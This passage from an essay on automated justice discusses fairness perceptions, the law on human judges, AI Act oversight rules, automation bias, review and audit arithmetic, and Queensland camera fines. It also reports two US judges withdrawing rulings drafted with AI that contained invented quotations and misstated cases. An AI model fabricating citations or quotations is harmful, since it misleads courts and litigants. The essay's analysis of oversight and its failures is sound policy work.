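People rated human judges as fairer by about half a point. The gap was not clearly larger for the prison sentence than for the camera. A hearing and an understandable decision raised the algorithm's fairness ratings about as much as the human's. In the second experiment, their effects add up to 0.582, almost exactly the drop in ratings from using an algorithm. So participants rated an algorithm with both features about as fair as a human judge with neither, and a human judge with both as fairer than either.

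Chen and colleagues also asked why people preferred humans. Beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29.3% of the gap and beliefs about thoroughness for 27.3%. The judge's understanding of John's perspective explained 12%, and his chance to voice his arguments only 2%. If this is right, people mostly doubt that machines are good at the job, and evidence of good performance could change their minds. But the researchers did not vary these beliefs themselves, so the percentages depend on strong statistical assumptions that nobody can check.

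The participants read short stories and might have felt differently about losing their own cases. They were all American and answered before ChatGPT existed. More importantly, a procedure can seem fair without being fair. Chen and colleagues warn that a cynical designer could offer long hearings that never affect the outcome, or reassuring but false explanations. Robodebt, for example, would still have been unlawful even if every complaint had received a sympathetic hearing.

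### Does human rights law require a human judge?

In a 2025 report to the UN General Assembly on AI in the courts, Margaret Satterthwaite, the Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, argued that the right to a fair tribunal requires access to a human judge. Such reports influence debates about treaties but do not bind states, so the force of her claim depends on the law that supports it.

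The main treaty, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, guarantees a "competent, independent and impartial tribunal established by law". It does not require the tribunal to be human, probably because nobody in 1966 thought that necessary. The committee that monitors the treaty describes a tribunal as a body independent of government, whatever its name. A supporter of machine judges could argue that suitable software meets this description.

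European case law makes that argument difficult. In *Guðmundur Andri Ástráðsson v. Iceland* (2020), the European Court of Human Rights held that a tribunal must consist of judges chosen for their "technical competence and moral integrity". Software might have the competence, but it is hard to see how a selection panel could assess its integrity. The case concerned irregular appointments, though, and no international court appears to have ruled on a machine judge.

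A person can have access to a human judge even if a machine decides the case first. In *Öztürk v. Germany* (1984), a case about a driver fined for a minor traffic offence, the European court allowed officials to impose such penalties as long as the driver could then take the case to a proper tribunal. By the same reasoning, a state might let a machine fine the cyclist if a human court would then hear her evidence and decide the case afresh. People can also waive some fair trial rights, as they do when they agree to private arbitration.

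The law gives clearer protection to people in custody. Under the Covenant, the police must bring anyone they arrest on a criminal charge promptly before "a judge or other officer authorized by law to exercise judicial power". The European Convention contains almost the same words. One purpose of this rule is to let the judge see the prisoner and ask how the police have treated him. A state that brought him before a computer instead would struggle to argue that it had complied.

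## Does human review catch the machine's errors, and what else can?

Bringing a prisoner before a human judge protects him only if the judge looks into his case. Rules that put a human in charge of a machine have the same weakness, because that person can fail to check the machine's work.

### What the AI Act asks of an overseer

The AI Act's rule on human oversight, set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*, will cover high-risk systems for courts and police from December 2027. Suppliers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, spot malfunctions, interpret and override its output, and stop it safely. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

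A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people at a distance, such as the one that named the cyclist. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. But EU or national lawmakers can exempt police, border and asylum systems if they consider the double check disproportionate, and a parliament could easily decide that it is for a small fine.

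Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) write in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that Article 14 appears to be the first rule of EU law to name a cognitive bias, but they doubt that awareness of the bias will achieve much by itself. The duty falls on the supplier, who controls the screen and the manual, but workload, training and fatigue depend on the police force or court that uses the system. A supplier might also think a printed warning is enough. The officer who has 18 seconds for each charge could remember that warning and still have no time to check the match. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the Act should be read as requiring measures that reduce the bias in practice, and that the organisations using the system share the duty.

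Safeguards against automation bias would be difficult to enforce because one bad approval does not prove bias, since careful reviewers make mistakes too. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts who examine the reviewers' working conditions, for instance by checking the time stamps in the log. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that ordinary compliance tests cannot easily establish whether oversight is effective.

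### Do people defer to machines?

*Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, reports an experiment in which people did a simulated flying task with an automated aid. Some participants missed a problem because the aid had not pointed it out, and others followed the aid even though more reliable information contradicted it. People made fewer of these errors when the researchers held them accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. A reviewer who may have to explain an approval will therefore probably check it more carefully than one whose supervisor only asks how many cases she has cleared.

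In experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with civil servants, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc found that participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm than a human expert who gave equivalent advice (*Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, 2022). Some of what looks like automation bias may be ordinary deference to advice. The experiments did not measure how many wrongful fines a working reviewer catches, and Laux and Ruschemeier describe research on how people work with AI as still emerging.

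*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 such policies and found that people are mostly unable to do the required checking. It also found that the policies therefore make faulty systems look acceptable, give the public a false sense of security, and let agencies and vendors avoid accountability. *The False Comfort of Human Oversight as an Antidote to A.I. Harm* (Green and Kak, 2021) noted the irony that agencies ask humans to oversee algorithms that the agencies bought to make up for human deficiencies.

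That irony is less damaging than it sounds, because someone who would be slow and inconsistent at deciding 10,000 cases might still be good at checking one fact in each. Green's second problem also depends on the first, because the reviewers' presence isn't a false comfort if an agency can show that they catch the errors. Green proposes that agencies should have to produce this evidence and justify using the algorithm at all, and that the public should be able to review and approve their case before the system goes into use.

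### When review adds more errors than it removes

Suppose a machine makes 10,000 decisions and gets 100 of them wrong. Reviewers examine every decision and catch 40 of the mistakes, but they also overturn 297 (3%) of the 9,900 correct decisions. The machine's other 60 mistakes remain, so 357 decisions are now wrong instead of 100. At five minutes per decision, the review takes about 833 hours.

Review reduces the number of wrong decisions only if

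*d* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*)

where *e* is the machine's error rate, *d* is the share of its mistakes that reviewers catch, and *f* is the share of its correct decisions that they wrongly overturn. The table keeps the machine's error rate at 1% and changes the reviewers.

| Mistakes caught | Correct decisions overturned | Wrong decisions after review |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 40% | 3% | 357 |
| 100% | 3% | 297 |
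| 40% | 0.4% | 100 |
| 40% | 0.1% | 70 |
| 80% | 0.1% | 30 |

Better detection alone cannot make this review worthwhile, since even reviewers who caught every mistake would leave 297 decisions wrong by overturning correct ones. They have to overturn fewer correct decisions. If they catch 40% of mistakes, they break even when they overturn about 0.4% of correct decisions. An agency could require reviewers to write down their evidence before overturning a decision, but the extra work might also discourage them from correcting real mistakes.

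The agency could also send reviewers only the decisions most likely to be wrong. The original reviewers, who catch 40% of mistakes and wrongly overturn 3% of correct decisions, fix more mistakes than they add if the machine is wrong in more than about 7% of the cases they review. Suppose the 500 decisions about which the machine was least certain contain 60 of its 100 mistakes. If the reviewers check only those 500, they catch 24 mistakes and add about 13, leaving 89 wrong decisions after 42 hours of work. The cyclist's case would probably be among the 500, because its score of 71 was just above the threshold of 70, but a false match with a score of 95 would not be reviewed.

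#### Some errors are worse than others

The count so far treats every wrong decision as equally bad. But if all 10,000 decisions are fines for crossing on red, overturning a correct fine lets off a guilty rider, while upholding a mistaken one punishes an innocent rider. The reviewers let off 297 guilty riders and spared 40 innocent ones, or about seven guilty for each innocent. The 18th-century English jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. The full review is worth having by that standard, if the state will pay for 21 hours of work per innocent person spared.

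In a benefits office, a reviewer who overturns a correct grant takes money from someone entitled to it. Reviewers' errors there can be as harmful as the machine's, and a review that raised the number of mistakes from 100 to 357 would be indefensible.

The AI Act's two-person check protects more innocent people than a single reviewer does. If two reviewers each miss 60% of false matches and work independently, both miss only 36%, so they spare 64 of the 100 innocent riders instead of 40. But both must also confirm each correct match, so they let off about 585 guilty riders instead of 297. That is 12 more guilty riders let off for each additional innocent one spared, which is hard to justify for a small fine but easy to justify for an arrest. If the second reviewer can see that the first has already approved the match, she may just agree and add no protection.

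All these rates are invented, but an agency could measure its own. It could add 50 fines it knows to be wrong to the reviewers' ordinary work, without telling them which. If they caught 20, their true detection rate would still be quite uncertain, probably between about 28% and 54%. A separate panel could estimate wrongful overrides by re-examining decisions the reviewers had overturned. This works best for questions of fact, such as who was riding the bicycle, because many legal questions have no agreed answer.

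### Two court orders that skipped the check

Review cannot catch errors in a document that skips it. In 2025, two American federal judges withdrew AI-assisted rulings that were early drafts and had not been through their usual review. Both judges normally require several levels of review, including software that checks citations.

Judge Wingate's clerk used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft a temporary order. The court replaced the order three days later, after the defendants asked for corrections. In a letter answering questions from the Senate, Wingate (2025) called this "a lapse in human oversight". A second clerk must now review every draft independently before it reaches the judge, and staff must attach printouts of all the cases cited. The printouts are a good safeguard against invented cases because nobody can print an invented case from a legal database.

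Neals had banned his staff from using generative AI for legal research and drafting, but only verbally. He has since put the ban in writing. His faulty opinion, in a securities lawsuit, had been public for 22 days when the defence lawyers wrote to him. According to Grassley (2025), they had found quoted statements their clients denied making, quotations that did not appear in the decisions cited, and cases whose outcomes the opinion had misstated. Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings* reports that Neals later issued a corrected opinion that again refused to dismiss the lawsuit. The errors had still given the defendants good reason to doubt the reasoning.

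*Two Federal Judges Apologize For Issuing Opinions With AI Hallucinations*, a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, advises litigants to check any decision that goes against them for invented material, since this costs less than an appeal. That is sensible for a company with a law firm, but the cyclist may have no lawyer, and a false face match is much harder to check than a false citation.

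The judges' new rules add review, but the existing reviews failed because someone could publish a draft that had not gone through them. A court could make its filing system reject any order that a second person has not approved, but neither judge mentions such a block.

The federal courts' interim guidance recommends that users independently verify everything AI produces and cautions against delegating decisions to it (Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, 2025). *Guardrails First* (Murph, 2026) describes a firmer policy in the local courts of Washington, D.C., which forbids such delegation and makes each user responsible for accuracy. These rules make clear who has to check, but a clear rule does not ensure that the person does so, as Neals's intern showed by breaking one.

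It is also unclear how often such errors occur. The Administrative Office does not systematically track what judges do about suspected AI use in court filings. Murph reports that a database kept by the French lawyer Damien Charlotin listed 808 American cases involving AI-invented material by March 2026. The database can include only cases in which someone noticed the invented material.

### From 208 million assessments to 114,000 fines

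In Queensland, Australia, reviewers reject most of the photos that AI flags as possible driving offences. The state's road cameras photograph drivers, and the AI looks for people holding a phone or not wearing a seatbelt properly. Staff at the company that supplies the system check every flagged photo. Two people at the state's revenue office then check the remaining photos and decide whether to issue a fine, which the driver can contest in court. The table gives the 2024 figures from the Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025).

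| Stage | Number | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---:|---:|
| Assessments by the AI | 208.4 million | |
| Assessments checked by the company's staff | 2.7 million | 1.3% |
| Possible offences checked by the revenue office | 137,000 | 5% |
| Fines, including those later withdrawn | 114,000 | 83% |

The system can assess the same photo for both offences, so the number of assessments is not the number of drivers. Only about 4% of the assessments that the AI passed on led to a fine. Like the traffic robots, the cameras produce many false alarms because most people obey the law. The low figure is also partly deliberate, since the audit office explains that sending so many cases to the company's staff lets them check more of the AI's work while its accuracy improves. Without human reviewers, the state would presumably have set the AI to pass on far fewer cases.

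The AI also makes the human checks practical. If each photo takes five seconds to check, the company's staff need 3,750 hours a year for 2.7 million assessments. Checking all 208.4 million would take about 289,000 hours.

Queensland's reviewers have an easier job than the officer who approves the cyclist's charge. The photo often shows whether a driver is holding a phone, and the company's staff reject 95% of what they see, so they have little reason to assume that the machine is right. Automation bias is a greater danger at the revenue office, where staff approve 83% of cases and know that someone has already checked them. Having two people review each case there is a sensible precaution, provided that they judge it separately.

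These totals are good evidence that human review changes outcomes, but they do not show how many of the 114,000 fines were wrong or how many offences were among the 205.7 million assessments that the AI filtered out. The transport department audits the AI every week to check that its results agree with human assessments. To estimate how many fines were wrong, independent reviewers would have to examine the original photos for a random sample of fines.

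The auditors also found problems that nobody could discover by looking at photos. The department had not done the full ethical risk assessment that state policy had required since 2024, and it had no central list of the AI systems it used. The auditor-general then briefed a Queensland parliamentary committee on the report and took its questions.

### What appeals, samples and alarms can find

Appeals find errors that the people affected can recognise and are willing to contest. The cyclist knows she was at work, so she can object. A claimant whose benefit is £5 a week too low because of a software error may never find out. Many people don't respond even when they could, including most of those who get letters under England's single justice procedure.

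Appeals are also weak evidence of the error rate. Suppose a machine fines 10,000 riders, 100 of whom are innocent, and 10 of the innocent riders and 90 of the guilty ones appeal. If the court decides every appeal correctly, it reverses 10% of the fines it reviews, although only 1% of all the fines were wrong, and the 90 innocent riders who didn't appeal still pay. Appeal to a human is therefore a necessary remedy for the people who use it, but a poor way to monitor a machine.

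A random audit covers people who never complain. If an auditor examines 300 randomly chosen decisions and finds no errors, she can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. If 1% of decisions were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The upper limit is about 3 divided by the sample size, so lowering it to 0.1% would take 3,000 error-free cases.

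This assumes that the auditor notices every error in her sample. If she catches only 40%, as the reviewers do, the limit rises to about 2.5%. She should therefore spend much longer on each case than they do. At an hour each, 300 cases take 300 hours, far less than the 833 hours needed to review all 10,000.

A small sample can easily miss an error that affects few people. If 2% of cases involve riders photographed in the dark, and the matcher misidentifies one in five of them, these errors make up 0.4% of all decisions. A sample of 300 then has about a 30% chance of containing none of them. The auditor should deliberately include extra cases with photos taken in the dark. An audit also helps only the people in its sample, unless the agency finds everyone else affected by the same problem.

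Outside auditors, such as Queensland's, can ask why the threshold is 70 or whether anyone tested the system at night. They can find that a rule is wrong in every case, which a reviewer would miss by checking only whether staff followed it. But they depend on access and honest answers, as Australia's ombudsman learned when an official misled him about Robodebt.

Limiting the penalties a machine can impose and the kinds of cases it can decide reduces the damage from its errors, though it doesn't find them. If a machine may only issue fines of up to £66 for offences with simple facts, 100 mistakes cost innocent people at most £6,600, which the state can refund. For the limits to last, the state has to resist extending a cheap procedure to more serious offences.

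An automatic suspension rule would use appeals to detect a rise in the machine's errors. Suppose courts normally reverse about ten of a machine's decisions a week, and the law suspends the machine whenever they reverse more than 20 in a week. Chance alone would trigger a suspension about once in 12 years. If reversals doubled to an average of 20 a week, the rule would have a 44% chance of stopping the machine each week and a 90% chance of stopping it within four weeks.

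The alarm works only if people appeal and courts decide quickly. Officials could also keep the count low by withdrawing doubtful fines before a court rules, so withdrawn fines should count as reversals. The rule cannot detect a machine that has always made many errors, because its usual number of reversals would already be high. To catch such a machine, the law needs a maximum error rate and an audit to measure it. Someone must also be ready to take over the cases, because a court that has dismissed most of its magistrates will be reluctant to switch off the machine, even if the rule requires it.

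#### Telling the legislature

*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) proposes that governments notify a legislative oversight body within 72 hours of authorising an autonomous cyber weapon. The government would confirm that officials had established who was responsible and whether the attack was proportionate, and would identify the targets and likely side effects. The body could then question, in closed session, the technical staff who had carried out the internal review. Malik and colleagues reason that a written assurance is easy to fabricate, but that false testimony is hard to keep consistent under questioning. They say they know of no direct test of this.

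Malik and colleagues compared oversight bodies in six democracies and concluded that at most one, the intelligence committees of the US Congress, could lawfully receive such a notice today. The laws that give these bodies access to secrets often exclude particular ongoing operations. The researchers made these classifications themselves and checked them with a language model, so a specialist in German or French law might disagree.

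The proposal by Malik and colleagues concerns offensive cyber weapons, but part of it would transfer well to courts and police. They criticise an American rule under which the armed forces report cyber operations in quarterly briefings, which need not include when anyone authorised a particular system. Similarly, a parliament could not learn from an annual total of automated fines that the police had lowered the matching threshold in March. A law could require the police to report each such change. Malik and colleagues also warn that officials could avoid a reporting duty that begins only once they have made some internal finding, so the duty should begin with the authorisation itself.

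Waiting until 72 hours after authorisation would be too late for a machine court. Such a court rarely needs secrecy or haste, so the government could publish its tests and seek Parliament's approval before the first case, as Green suggests. Members of Parliament would not find the cyclist's false match, but they could refuse to allow convictions based on a score of 71.

### What each stage of the cyclist's case would need

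The safeguards should depend on what the state can undo. A proposal for the cyclist's fine might look like this.

| Stage | Before the machine's output takes effect | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Two people separately compare the images before the police use a name | Regular tests with volunteers, including in the dark |
| Accuse | A prosecutor watches the video and reads any reply | Deliberate errors among the files, to see whether she catches them |
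| Convict | A magistrate hears the case if the cyclist denies being the rider | Random audits of convictions, including guilty pleas |
| Enforce | No money leaves her account until the time for objecting has passed | A refund with interest if a court sets the conviction aside |
| Review | A person who has not handled the case gets the raw video and the full log | Reversals and withdrawn fines count towards suspension |

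Some of this would be excessive for riders who admit the offence. If a rider confirms that she is the person in the video and accepts the penalty, a machine could issue the fine, with audits to look for false admissions. Without the two-person check, a court could still correct a wrong fine, but many people would pay without complaining. A spoken warning that creates no record needs no approval.

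Refunds and appeals are not enough for detention, because the state cannot give back a night in a cell. Before police hold someone because of a match, a human with the time and authority to let them go needs to check the images and the person's account. If the machine has already blocked the person's way, someone should be able to release them at once. A longer detention needs a prompt hearing before a human judge. The two-person check would often be justified here, since a wrongful arrest is much worse than a few minutes' delay.

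A human with a live view of the scene should decide on each use of force before it happens. The operator of a remote-controlled robot can do this from a safe distance. Giving a human supervisor half a second to stop the machine is not enough.

Audits could not justify letting a machine decide whether to use force until it had used force many times. If a police robot used force 20 times without a mistake, its true error rate could still be as high as about 14%. Simulations could supply more cases, but only police experience on real streets could show whether those were the right ones.
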